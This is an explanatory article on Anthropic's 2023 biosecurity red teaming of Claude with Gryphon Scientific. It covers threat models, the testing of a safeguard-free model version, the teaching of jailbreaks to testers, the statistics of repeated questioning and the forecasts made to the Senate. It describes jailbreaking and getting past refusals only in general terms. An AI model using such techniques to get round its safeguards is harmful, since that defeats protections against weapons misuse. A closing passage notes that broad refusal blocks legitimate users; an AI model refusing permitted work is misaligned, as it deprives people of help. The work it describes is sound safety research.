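# Anthropic's 2023 Biosecurity Red Teaming of Claude with Gryphon Scientific

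## Who took part, and what the terms mean

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic hired biosecurity specialists, chiefly a consultancy called Gryphon Scientific, to find out whether its language model Claude could help someone make a biological weapon. The specialists spent more than 150 hours on this over about six months. Anthropic published a short summary on 26 July 2023 but kept the detailed findings private. The day before, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited the work to a US Senate subcommittee while arguing for new rules on AI. Some biosecurity scholars doubted the conclusions, and other researchers ran experiments on the disputed points. Testing by outside specialists later became common among the large AI developers.

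### Language models and red teaming

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of writing to produce text. Time reported in July 2023 that, at the core of this training, Anthropic had the system predict the next word of every sentence in its training text, and the system adjusted itself according to whether it was right. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. Anthropic explained in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that the training text includes scientific papers, books and online discussion, so the model learns virology along with other subjects.

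Red teaming is adversarial testing to uncover bad behaviour, as Amodei (2023) explained to senators in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*. It is needed because developers cannot tell from a finished model how it will answer every question. The tester acts as an ill-intentioned user would, asking for harmful things and looking for wordings that get past a refusal (a "jailbreak"). Developers use the results to improve their safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop a model from giving harmful help. Red teaming is exploratory, whereas an evaluation is a repeatable test that scores a model on fixed tasks or questions. Experts can turn what they learn from red teaming into evaluations. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's July summary, gave the name "frontier threats red teaming" to work of this kind by subject experts on dangers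 to national security, with biology as the trial run.

Biosecurity means preventing the theft, diversion or deliberate misuse of biological knowledge, skills, materials and technology. This definition comes from a 2018 Gryphon project described in the Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*. The project distinguished biosecurity from biodefence, which covers detecting an attack, responding to it and tracing who did it. Biosafety, a related field, deals with laboratory accidents.

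### Knowledge, uplift and threat models

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. It is different from the model "knowing" a subject, which often means that it answers questions on the subject correctly.

A test of whether a model makes people better at baking sourdough bread might use forty people who have never baked. Twenty get a search engine, twenty get a search engine and the model, and judges taste the loaves without knowing who baked which. The group with only the search engine is the baseline. If ten people in each group bake a decent loaf, the model has provided no uplift, even if it can answer every exam question about fermentation, because people did just as well with free recipes and videos. If eighteen succeed with the model and ten without it, the uplift is forty percentage points.

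Conversely, a model that muddles the chemistry might still help a beginner a great deal if it can work out from their description why a loaf came out flat. Or perhaps neither group gets far, because success depends on the feel of the dough. This is tacit knowledge, which bakers learn with their hands and seldom write down. Much of the later argument about Claude concerns how much of laboratory biology depends on knowledge of this kind.

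Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's founder, drew the same line between knowledge and uplift. Red teaming had produced correct answers, wrote Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, but it could not establish that such knowledge was enough by itself, or that a chatbot supplied it better than a search engine or a library. (Anthropic's July summary also uses the word "baseline" for something different, a first measurement of the risk to set later ones against. Here it always means what people achieve without the model.)

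A threat model is a stated account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and which obstacles now stop them. Without one, a tester can't tell whether an alarming answer is actually dangerous. Anthropic and its experts first settled what kind of information is dangerous, how the pieces combine, and how accurate and frequent the answers must be before they matter. They reasoned that harm usually requires many accurate pieces in a row, so a single harmful-sounding reply achieves little. Suppose, for illustration, that a task has ten steps and a model gives correct advice on each one 80 per cent of the time, independently. A person who follows the advice blindly gets all ten right only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power of ten). At 95 per cent a step, the figure is about 60 per cent. A modest gain in reliability can therefore change the threat a good deal. A skilled person who catches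 the errors needs less reliability, so a threat model has to specify the user as well as the steps.

### Anthropic and Gryphon Scientific

In early 2023, Anthropic was a young company that had developed a chatbot and was known for caution. Ahead of the Senate hearing, Axios (2023) introduced Amodei as the head of a firm that had taken longer than rivals such as OpenAI to release products. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its charter legally commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. Amodei, who had worked at OpenAI, expected severe risks from AI within a few years but was still building it. He gave the senators three reasons: the benefits would be profound if developers could contain the risks, an American withdrawal would hand the technology to adversaries, and the best protections against powerful AI often need powerful AI themselves.

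Gryphon was a research and policy consultancy in Takoma Park, Maryland, that opened in 2005, according to Washington Technology's *Deloitte acquires public health research firm*. Its main customer was the federal government. In the year before its sale, it received about $5.5 million in unclassified prime contracts, nearly all from the departments of Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Defense.

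Gryphon's best-known work concerned "gain-of-function" research, here meaning experiments likely to make certain viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The White House paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned Gryphon to assess the risks and benefits independently for the NSABB, the federal advisory board that had to recommend a policy (NSABB, 2016). The assessment, finished in April 2016, covered laboratory accidents, deliberate acts against laboratories, the misuse of published information, and the benefits of the research. The part on misuse of information addresses a question close to the one Anthropic later asked about a chatbot.

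The NIH had also wanted an absolute figure for the risk of an accident, but Gryphon could give only a relative measure. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that too much basic data was missing, above all on human error. Casagrande was similarly open about the chatbot work in December 2023, when he called the lack of large comparative experiments a major shortcoming.

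Four years before the 2023 work with Claude, Gryphon's staff estimated in a *Nature Biotechnology* article, which the Pandora Report summarises, that a new biotechnology can come within reach of people with fairly little skill and money less than four and a half years after its discovery. People who already expect barriers to biotechnology to fall may be quicker to conclude that a chatbot lowers them too. Gryphon's staff may also be right, and few others had spent as long on the question.

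Casagrande earned his doctorate in biology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2001. From December 2002 to March 2003 he headed the biological analysis laboratory of the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq, according to MIT News' *Proof of Iraqi weapons still elusive, U.N. inspector says*. Much of the job was judging whether an innocent site could also serve a weapons programme. At a brewery, for example, inspectors had to decide whether it really made beer. His staff for the language model work had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity.

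Gryphon is no longer an independent firm. The consulting and accounting group Deloitte (2024) announced on 29 April 2024 that it had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets and that Gryphon's team would join its staff. Deloitte did not disclose the price.

Anthropic's summary refers to "top biosecurity experts" without naming Gryphon, though at one point the word "experts" links to the firm's website. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (November 2023) reported that Anthropic had hired Gryphon, and Casagrande confirmed the connection the following month. Neither account names any other participant.

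### Why crowdworkers were not enough

Anthropic had done red teaming before, on a much larger scale and with ordinary members of the public. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, people who take on small paid tasks online. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. After every turn the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attempts. The researchers used the workers' choices to train a second model that scores how harmless a reply is, then used those scores to make the assistant safer.

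This design is sensible for hate speech, bullying or advice on how to cheat, since most adults can recognise those harms. Even so, raters often disagreed. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, their agreement with one another and with the original worker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The highest figure the researchers obtained was 0.55, when they left out the original worker and reduced the rating to a yes or a no.

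Specialist biology raises a more serious problem than disagreement, because lay testers cannot tell whether a confident paragraph about laboratory procedure is sound or invented. They can only rate how alarming it looks, so they may count fluent nonsense as a success. They would also give no credit to a dull but correct remark about why an experiment keeps failing, which they would be unlikely to ask for even though it might be the most useful thing the model could offer.

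Ganguli and colleagues saw part of this themselves. Some workers had asked for instructions on making weapons or illegal drugs, and the researchers did not know whether those workers could judge the replies. They also noticed that nobody had tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, and thought that more experts among the testers might have filled this gap. They proposed, among other remedies, asking outside organisations with specialist knowledge to do the red teaming. Anthropic did this when it approached Gryphon, at about the time OpenAI was using outside experts to test GPT-4.

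### The order of events in 2023

Gryphon began working with language model developers in February 2023, and Casagrande wrote that Anthropic "originally approached" the firm. The February start fits the six months of work that both Amodei and Anthropic mentioned in July.

On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for risks that included biosecurity, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). A longer text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), called for significant attention to how a system could lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons. It covered only models more powerful overall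 than any then on the market, and it listed Claude 2 among the existing models, so the pledge did not require Anthropic to test the Claude it was already selling. Anthropic had voluntarily started testing months earlier, and it wrote that it had advocated for the commitments.

Amodei testified on 25 July before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) lists the other witnesses as the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic published its summary on 26 July. In September it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its precautions to the dangers its models pose.

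Casagrande gave his written statement on 6 December, for a forum on AI risk that Senator Chuck Schumer had convened. It says far more about the method than Anthropic had released. Until then, for more than four months, anyone judging the July warnings had little information beyond the company's own outline.

A White House briefing from the same year is easy to confuse with the Claude exercise. Casagrande brought a box of test tubes to show officials what a chatbot had told a user to assemble, a scene that opens Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024). Hiebert's *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon* (2025) identified the chatbot as Claude. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reported that it was ChatGPT, and that the biologist Kevin Esvelt had questioned it and packed the box, which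 a colleague took to the meeting. The Times interviewed Esvelt, so its account is better supported, and the demonstration should not count as evidence about Claude.

Outsiders cannot tell which version of Claude the specialists tested. Anthropic referred to "our model", Amodei to "today's AI systems" and Casagrande to "frontier LLMs". Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, near the end of the six months, and its announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), compares it with the earlier Claude 1.3, so at least two versions existed during the work.

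## How the biosecurity experts tested Claude

Anthropic first agreed with the specialists on what to look for, then had them question the model at length, and finally turned what they had learned into tests it could repeat without them. The clearest outline of this process is Anthropic's case study in the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, in which members of this industry body describe their own exercises.

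### Agreeing what to look for

The specialists and Anthropic began with the threat models that progress in AI could make worse. For each one, they identified the obstacles that would matter most if someone overcame them. They then identified "diagnostic tasks", which a model can complete only if it has the relevant ability. A diagnostic task for the beginner whose sourdough comes out flat would describe the loaf and ask for the cause. A question about the history of sourdough would be useless, because a correct answer wouldn't help the beginner fix the bread.

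Amodei thought that many people had missed this point. In an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he said that anyone can get a chatbot to produce frightening statements about biology, but that a search engine often supplies the same material. The specialists instead worked through "the entire workflow" of an attack. They looked for information that is scattered across textbooks or that nobody has written down, such as how to infer the cause of a particular laboratory failure. Amodei had described the question to senators in similar terms, as whether current systems could fill in some of the more difficult steps.

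Starting from obstacles makes the result depend on the specialists' list. If nobody can turn the hardest obstacle into a written question, a model can do well on every diagnostic task without helping anyone overcome that obstacle.

### More than 150 hours with the model

The 150 hours averaged about six hours a week over six months, and would take one person roughly four full working weeks. Semafor credited all of the hours to Gryphon. Anthropic did not say whether an hour with three experts counted as one hour or three. It recommended at least 100 hours for any exercise of this kind, with subject specialists and language model specialists working together.

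Anthropic spent part of the time teaching the biologists how to converse with the model and how to jailbreak it, because someone new to chatbots can get a poor answer from a model that is able to give a good one. *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), published by Anthropic, describes an outside test that had suffered from a similar problem. A non-profit called the Alignment Research Center had audited the company's models for other dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves. Auditors usually keep their methods from the company they are auditing, and when Anthropic read the report, it realised that it could have helped them find more worrying behaviour had it known what they were trying. A developer's help therefore makes a test of ability more accurate, but it also involves the developer in testing its own model.

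### Why the experts tested without the public safeguards

The experts used Claude through a custom-built secure interface, without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic runs on its public product. They still had to learn jailbreaks, so the model presumably kept some of its refusal training. They probably tested something between a raw model and the chatbot that customers used.

Safeguards make it harder to measure a model's ability because a refusal looks like ignorance. A biology test run with the safeguards on could therefore be falsely reassuring. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with a test of social bias, on which some of its models got a perfect score of zero. The staff were pleased until a colleague asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, which they were not.

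Amodei told Patel that current training methods do not remove worrying knowledge from a model and only teach it not to output that knowledge. Anyone who gets past the refusals or steals the model can use it. Amodei conceded that a state would succeed in stealing Anthropic's model if it made this its top priority. In 2025 Anthropic said it let trusted testers use a version without safeguards because this allows a more accurate estimate of the most the technology can do.

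The risk from the public product also depends on its safeguards. Suppose an unrestricted model answers a question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the product's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 such requests. A customer would have a 0.9 per cent chance of getting a correct answer on one try. The customer could try again, but each attempt would be another chance for the monitoring systems to detect them. The 2023 tests measured something like the 90 per cent figure and give no information about how often the safeguards stop requests. Anthropic also changed the product after the tests. Amodei testified that the company had retrained its models to answer fewer harmful biology requests and had built systems to identify and disrupt users who break its rules.

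Microsoft tested both the model and the product, according to the Frontier Model Forum. More than 20 of its specialists first probed the raw GPT-4 model without Microsoft's safeguards. Later, more than 50 tested Bing Chat, the product built on GPT-4, with safeguards in place. They started from the list made in the first round and still found new risks, and Microsoft concluded that the model and the product each need testing.

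The gap between what a model can do and what its public version allows has since become very wide. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and it restricted direct access to vetted users. Another 2026 model, Fable 5, was released to the public with almost all biology queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Because of that block, a biology test of the public version would have shown very little about the model's abilities.

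### Turning expert probing into repeatable tests

Expert time is expensive, and a new model may arrive every few months. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes a process in which experts first probe the model ad hoc. As they learn which approaches work, they standardize them, and a language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations on their questions.

The variations are useful because scores are surprisingly sensitive to wording, which repeating a question in the same words would not reveal. On one popular multiple-choice test, Anthropic found that trivial changes, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A) or adding a space, could change accuracy by about 5 per cent.

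Marking the answers is harder to automate than asking the questions. In another of the Frontier Model Forum case studies, Google DeepMind had one language model write questions for a second and used a scoring program to pick out the offensive replies, which yielded about 500,000 questions that drew such replies. A program can learn to recognise offensiveness from ordinary examples, but in specialist biology somebody must first establish what a correct answer is, and this is largely what the experts spent their hours on.

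In October 2023, Anthropic still called red teaming "more art than science" and said that it lacked a standard procedure and that problems with security clearances and the law remained unsolved.

### Gryphon's questions and what they found

Casagrande said Gryphon's rubric had several dozen questions, aimed at critical gaps in knowledge along the whole pathway to a biological weapon. The team asked each question at least ten times. A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can get a correct answer on one try and a made-up answer on the next. A single try reveals little about how often either happens.

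The models often made mistakes or fabricated answers, but they answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. They gave useful, accurate and detailed information at every stage of the pathway. Experienced scientists got help mostly with subjects outside their training, while people with less training also got help diagnosing what had gone wrong in a difficult laboratory procedure. A team member with postdoctoral experience in the relevant kind of laboratory rated some of this troubleshooting advice at postdoctoral level.

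That rating came from a single well-qualified person. Casagrande did not report how often two experts marking the same answer agreed, or whether the markers knew which model had produced it. Lay raters in Anthropic's earlier crowdworker study had agreed rather poorly. Virologists marking virology answers should agree more often, but nobody outside the project can tell by how much.

Gryphon and the developers ran a second test on versions of the models that simulated those from several months or a year earlier. It involved "more than a dozen questions asked 10,000 times", and the simulated earlier versions were significantly less able to answer. Casagrande did not explain how the simulation worked. The test may have used smaller models in place of older ones, since Anthropic reported that its models became more capable as they got larger. Casagrande and Amodei both based a forecast about the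 next few years on the improvement.

### What ten answers can show, and what takes 10,000

Take a question that a model answers correctly 10 per cent of the time. The chance of ten wrong answers in a row is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. The chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries is the remainder:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

"Accurately at least sometimes" is therefore quite an easy standard to meet. If all the questions were equally hard, a model that was right on only 21 per cent of its tries would still get nine out of ten questions right at least once. Casagrande gave no percentages, so his "almost all" could describe a model that is wrong four times out of five.

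A plan with many steps requires much higher accuracy. In a ten-step plan like the earlier example, a model with a 90 per cent chance of getting each step right would get all ten right about 35 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent a step, that falls to about 0.1 per cent. The questions that the models answered "nearly always" correctly are therefore the more worrying part of the result.

Ten tries are too few to measure high reliability well. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time will score ten out of ten in 35 per cent of tests, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time will do so in 90 per cent. A tester who sees ten out of ten can't be sure which model it is, even though the first would complete the ten-step plan about a third of the time and the second about nine times out of ten.

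Ten tries are no better at the bottom of the scale. If one model is right 1 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent, ten tries will usually produce no correct answer from either (90 per cent of the time for the first, 82 per cent for the second). Even a model that is right a quarter of the time draws a blank in about one test in eighteen. More tries narrow the uncertainty in a way that a standard formula describes, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for scores of right or wrong. With a success rate p and n tries, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error in the measured rate, is

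√( p(1 − p) / n )

With 10,000 tries, the usual chance variation (one standard deviation) is 0.1 percentage points for the first model and 0.14 for the second. The first will nearly always score between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent, and the second between 1.7 and 2.3, so a tester can tell them apart. The table gives the same comparison as a count of correct answers, with one standard deviation after the ± sign.

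| Tries | Correct answers at a 1% success rate | Correct answers at a 2% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 0.2 ± 0.4 |
| 770 | 8 ± 3 | 15 ± 4 |
| 10,000 | 100 ± 10 | 200 ± 14 |

The middle row is there because Casagrande's wording is ambiguous. If Gryphon asked each question 10,000 times, the test produced at least 130,000 answers for each version of the model. If 10,000 was the total number of tries, each question had at most about 770, and the test could not reliably distinguish 1 per cent from 2 per cent on any single question, though it could for all the questions combined.

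A model that is right 2 per cent of the time is too unreliable to plan with, but its success rate can rise long before a user notices any improvement. Amodei gave Patel the example of models learning to add. They seem to succeed suddenly, but before then the probability they give to the correct answer has already risen from one in a million to one in a thousand. Patel suggested that the biological ability was improving in the same way, from one time in 100 to one in ten, and Amodei agreed. Patel's figures were an illustration, and neither man presented them as Gryphon's measurements.

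It is unclear whether people or software marked the answers. Forty questions asked ten times make 400 answers, and 150 hours would allow more than 20 minutes for each. The same hours would allow less than a minute each for 10,000 answers and about four seconds each for 130,000. With that many thousands of answers, software must have marked most of them, unless people did so outside the 150 hours. Software errors matter a great deal when correct answers are rare. If a model gets 1 per cent of answers right and the software passes one in every hundred wrong answers, the model appears to score about 2 per cent.

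Repeating the questions has another limit. Miller, who works at Anthropic, splits the uncertainty in a score into two parts. One comes from the randomness of the answers and shrinks as the tester asks again. The other comes from the choice of questions and shrinks only if the tester adds more of them. Suppose there are 13 questions, and the model's success rates on questions of this kind are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. As a measure of general ability in the field, the model's average score then has a standard error of about 14 percentage points with one answer per question, 9 with ten answers and 8 with 10,000.

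Testers who treat every repeated answer as new evidence will think their results are far more precise than they are. Such mistakes are common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical published standard errors for language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, warns that one model's results can differ between two tests by more than the reported gap between two models.

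The objection is weaker in Gryphon's case for two reasons. The team chose each question because it concerned a known obstacle, so the success rate on those questions matters in itself. And if Gryphon put the same questions to the earlier and later versions, as Casagrande's account implies, much of the luck in choosing them cancels out, because questions that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other. Miller recommends comparing two models this way wherever possible, and the comparison is probably the soundest part of Gryphon's design.

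Unfortunately, Casagrande did not say how large the improvement was. With 10,000 answers from each version, a rise from 50 to 52 per cent would be statistically significant but would mean little in practice. His further comment suggests a larger improvement. He thought that a year earlier the team would probably have concluded that the risk was low, because the models of that time did not understand scientific concepts.

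### Asking again, and knowing when to stop

All of this arithmetic treats the tries and the steps as independent. Real users benefit from being able to ask again when an answer disappoints them, but how much depends on two factors that the simple formula leaves out.

Repeated tries help less when questions differ in difficulty. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined a small language model that solved a set of 128 mathematics problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96 per cent of them at least once. The true figure was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems, however often it tried. The gap was much larger in *Large Language Monkeys*, where Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a very small model 10,000 tries at each of a set of programming problems. The model solved 0.02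 per cent of them on the first try. If the problems were equally hard, 10,000 tries should have raised that share to about 86 per cent, but it reached only 7.1 per cent. An average success rate across a rubric therefore overstates how much repeated tries help. Gryphon avoided part of this problem by counting question by question.

Asking a second chatbot may not help much either. Iyengar found that two models from different companies tended to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates.

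The other is whether the user can recognise a correct answer. Brown and colleagues separate "coverage", the share of problems for which at least one answer is correct, from "precision", the ability to pick that answer out. On a set of mathematics problems, going from 100 tries to 10,000 raised one model's coverage from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent. Common automatic methods for choosing a single answer improved at best from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent. Almost every problem had a correct answer among its samples, but these methods mostly failed to find it. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that more samples make a useful answer more likely to appear but no easier to recognise.

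Iyengar derives a formula for this. Let a be the chance that a given answer is correct and the user accepts it, and s the chance that the user accepts it whether or not it is correct. A user who stops at the first acceptable answer, and tries at most N times, ends up with a correct one with probability

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Suppose, as before, that the model gets a question right 10 per cent of the time, and that the user always recognises a correct answer but also believes one wrong answer in five. Then a is 0.10 and s is 0.28 (0.10 plus a fifth of 0.90). Ten tries give the user a correct answer about 34 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for someone who is never fooled. Unlimited tries raise the 34 per cent only to 36, because the user stops searching after believing a wrong answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same kind of ceiling in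 experiments on computer code, and its mathematical argument applies to any subject in which the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers.

The difference grows over a chain of steps. With one try at each of ten steps, a model that is right half the time produces a fully correct plan once in a thousand. If someone who can spot every error asks the same model up to ten times at each step, the plan is correct 99 per cent of the time. Programmers often come close to this, because running the code reveals many of the mistakes. In biology the check may be an experiment that takes days, uses up materials and can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice. Gryphon's experts could tell good answers from bad because they already knew the subject, so "accurately at least sometimes" describes what an expert could find in the answers, and a beginner would get less from them.

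Steps may also succeed or fail together. If a model's errors all come from one misunderstanding, it will tend to get the whole plan right or make several mistakes. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. The whole plan would be correct 90 per cent of the time if the steps always succeeded or failed together, compared with about 35 per cent if they were independent. Assuming independence can therefore considerably understate the danger when a user takes the first answer at every step.

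Gryphon's published results are not enough to show where Claude stood between these extremes. That would take success rates for each question, a measure of how often errors occurred together, and a trial with people of the relevant skill, including a group using only the internet. Casagrande acknowledged that the models of 2023 might make too many errors to help plan a scientific project with many steps.

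### A wider map of misuse

The rubric covered only weapons, so Anthropic hired Gryphon again to describe the kinds of biological misuse, more broadly, that most needed preventing. Anthropic could then train its models not to assist with them. Gryphon held a series of workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts and asked which scenarios they considered dangerous and which gaps in knowledge now keep those scenarios from happening, since a future model might fill those gaps. In effect, the workshops repeated the first step of the method with more people, who could notice what a small team had overlooked.

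The resulting list included damage to the environment and to industries that depend on biology, harm to particular communities, interference with laboratories, and the recovery of information that editors had removed from sensitive papers. Casagrande wanted the list to keep developers from viewing safety too narrowly. The workshops collected experts' concerns without testing any model, so the list doesn't show how much Claude could have helped with any of these. A longer list also makes training harder to get right, because much of the knowledge involved has ordinary uses in medicine, farming and conservation, and a model that refuses every question related to a listed danger will block many people with legitimate reasons to ask.

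## What Anthropic reported and told the Senate

Anthropic publicly described the specialists' findings in only a few paragraphs of its July 2023 summary, and Amodei gave senators a similarly short account the day before. Both said that the models of 2023 could give an attacker some help, but not much. Anthropic expected later models to give much more and presented the work as an early warning.

### The published findings

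Anthropic reported that the leading models could sometimes produce "sophisticated, accurate, useful, and detailed knowledge at an expert level". This happened infrequently in most of the areas the specialists studied, but often in the others. Anthropic did not name the areas or give rates for them.

The danger of such an uneven pattern depends on the user. Suppose a project draws on ten areas, and a model gives correct advice 90 per cent of the time in three of them and 10 per cent of the time in the other seven. Someone who knows none of the subjects and takes the first answer each time would get all ten right less than once in ten million attempts. A specialist who has mastered the seven areas where the model is weak needs it only for the other three, and would get all three right about 73 per cent of the time. Such a model would mainly help people who already have most of the skills, which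 fits Casagrande's report that experienced scientists got help mostly with subjects outside their training.

Anthropic also saw signs that models become more capable in biology as they get larger, and it thought that access to tools could make them more capable still. It concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone and complete tasks they otherwise couldn't. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that the danger might arrive in two to three years "rather than five or more".

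Anthropic made these statements about uplift without giving a measurement of it. In the same summary, it listed comparing a model with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run, and called that experiment very important. "Likely small today" was therefore a judgement, made after six months of work with experts.

In its October case study for the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic reused much of the July text but worded this conclusion differently. It now wrote that "future generations of LLMs", rather than "unmitigated LLMs", could speed up an attacker. It also left out the remark about tasks that would otherwise be out of reach and the estimate that the effects were small. The July text had implied that existing models already gave an attacker slight help, which Anthropic neither repeated nor denied in October.

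Anthropic did not explain the change, but the October wording is easier to defend. The case study is shorter, so an editor may have trimmed the qualifications, or Anthropic may have become more cautious about claiming a present effect it had not measured.

### The forecast Amodei gave senators

Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, privacy breaches and misinformation were already present. In the long term, highly autonomous systems might threaten humanity as a whole. He spent most of his time on the medium term, when systems might become good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them on a large scale. He told the subcommittee that these risks combined "imminence and severity" in an alarming way, and biology worried him most.

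He said that some steps in producing a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the hearing, he called this "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks". He said current AI systems could fill in some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". A "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that they would fill in all of them.

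The written version of this forecast is more modest than the spoken one. Amodei wrote that the risk would arise "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left out this condition when he spoke, although he went on to mention Anthropic's own safeguards. He also wrote that AI could widen the range of people with "the technical capability" for a large attack, but in speech he described AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". The spoken wording is stronger because a person may have the technical capability for an attack without ever wanting to carry one out.

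### The case for acting on weak evidence

Anthropic saw the weakness of the 2023 results as a reason to act on them quickly. It wrote that models were showing only the first signs of danger, "which makes this our window to evaluate nascent risks". By the time a model reliably helps attackers, its developer may have sold access to millions of people, or someone may have stolen it. Laws and testing bodies also take years to set up, so a country that starts only when a model is clearly dangerous will not have them in time.

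Amodei made a similar comparison at the hearing while discussing computer chips. He thought moving chip factories to the United States would take about five to seven years, while some "very scary applications" of AI might be two to three years away.

The argument has five premises:

1. Some of the knowledge needed for a biological attack is hard to find, and this holds attackers back.
2. Current models sometimes supply that knowledge.
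3. Newer models supply it more reliably than older ones.
4. The improvement will continue for at least two to three years.
5. Safeguards and laws take so long to build that the work has to begin before the danger arrives.

If all five are true, developers and governments should act now.

The tests gave direct evidence that models sometimes supply hard-to-find knowledge, because the specialists asked for it and could recognise correct answers. They also gave some evidence that models were improving, since Anthropic saw more ability in larger models and Gryphon found that simulated earlier versions did significantly worse. Neither published how large the improvement was, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was enough to matter.

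Biosecurity experts can only partly check the claim that missing knowledge holds attackers back. They are well placed to say which facts are hard to find. But whether the lack of those facts stops people depends on attackers' motives, money and laboratory skill, and asking a chatbot questions cannot settle that. Amodei himself called scarce knowledge only one of the things that keep people safe. If the other obstacles are large, a model could supply every missing fact and the number of people able to carry out an attack might hardly change.

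### Why Amodei expected the improvement to continue

The forecast of continued improvement came mainly from trends in AI as a whole. Amodei told senators that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of three quantities: the number of chips used in training, the speed of those chips, and the efficiency of the training algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year. Chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Multiplying his lowest figures and then his highest gives the yearly growth:

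2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 5.7

5 × 2 × 2 = 20

Doubling every two years means growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Over three years, these rates produce between 180-fold and 8,000-fold growth. Even the low figure is very large, which is why Amodei urged senators to write policy for the technology that would exist two or three years later.

These figures measure what goes into a model, however, not how much better it will become at a particular task, such as finding out why a laboratory procedure has failed. Amodei made the general point a week later in his interview with Patel. As developers scale up a model, its average error in predicting the next word falls so smoothly that they can sometimes forecast it to several significant figures. But "specific abilities are actually very hard to predict", he said, comparing them to the weather on a particular day.

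He thought biology would be among the subjects that improved because, as he described it, progress in biology requires knowing a great many things and connecting them, whereas physics requires someone to think and come up with a formula. Models already knew a lot, and he thought they were "just on the cusp" of being able to put it together. He had seen the same pattern of improvement in speech recognition, a video game and robotics. He thought the trend was very unlikely to stop, though he allowed that "we could hit a wall tomorrow".

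Even if the trend holds, the forecast depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose a model answered a hard question correctly 1 per cent of the time a year ago and 4 per cent of the time now. Two fairly natural ways to extend these results give very different forecasts. If the model gains three percentage points every year, it will reach 13 per cent in three years. If its odds of being right (the ratio of correct answers to wrong ones) keep growing about fourfold a year, it will reach about 75 per cent.

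Amodei did not tell senators which kind of curve he had in mind. His description of how models learn arithmetic, in which the probability of a correct answer multiplies long before anyone notices, resembles the faster kind. Someone who trusted every first answer from a model that was right 75 per cent of the time would complete a ten-step plan correctly only about 5 per cent of the time, if errors at each step were independent. The trend therefore has to be steep for models to supply "all the missing pieces" within three years.

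### How sure he was

Amodei's confidence seems to have varied with the setting. In his prepared remarks he spoke of a substantial risk. Answering a later question about countermeasures, he described the biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". Near the end of the hearing he advised Congress to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

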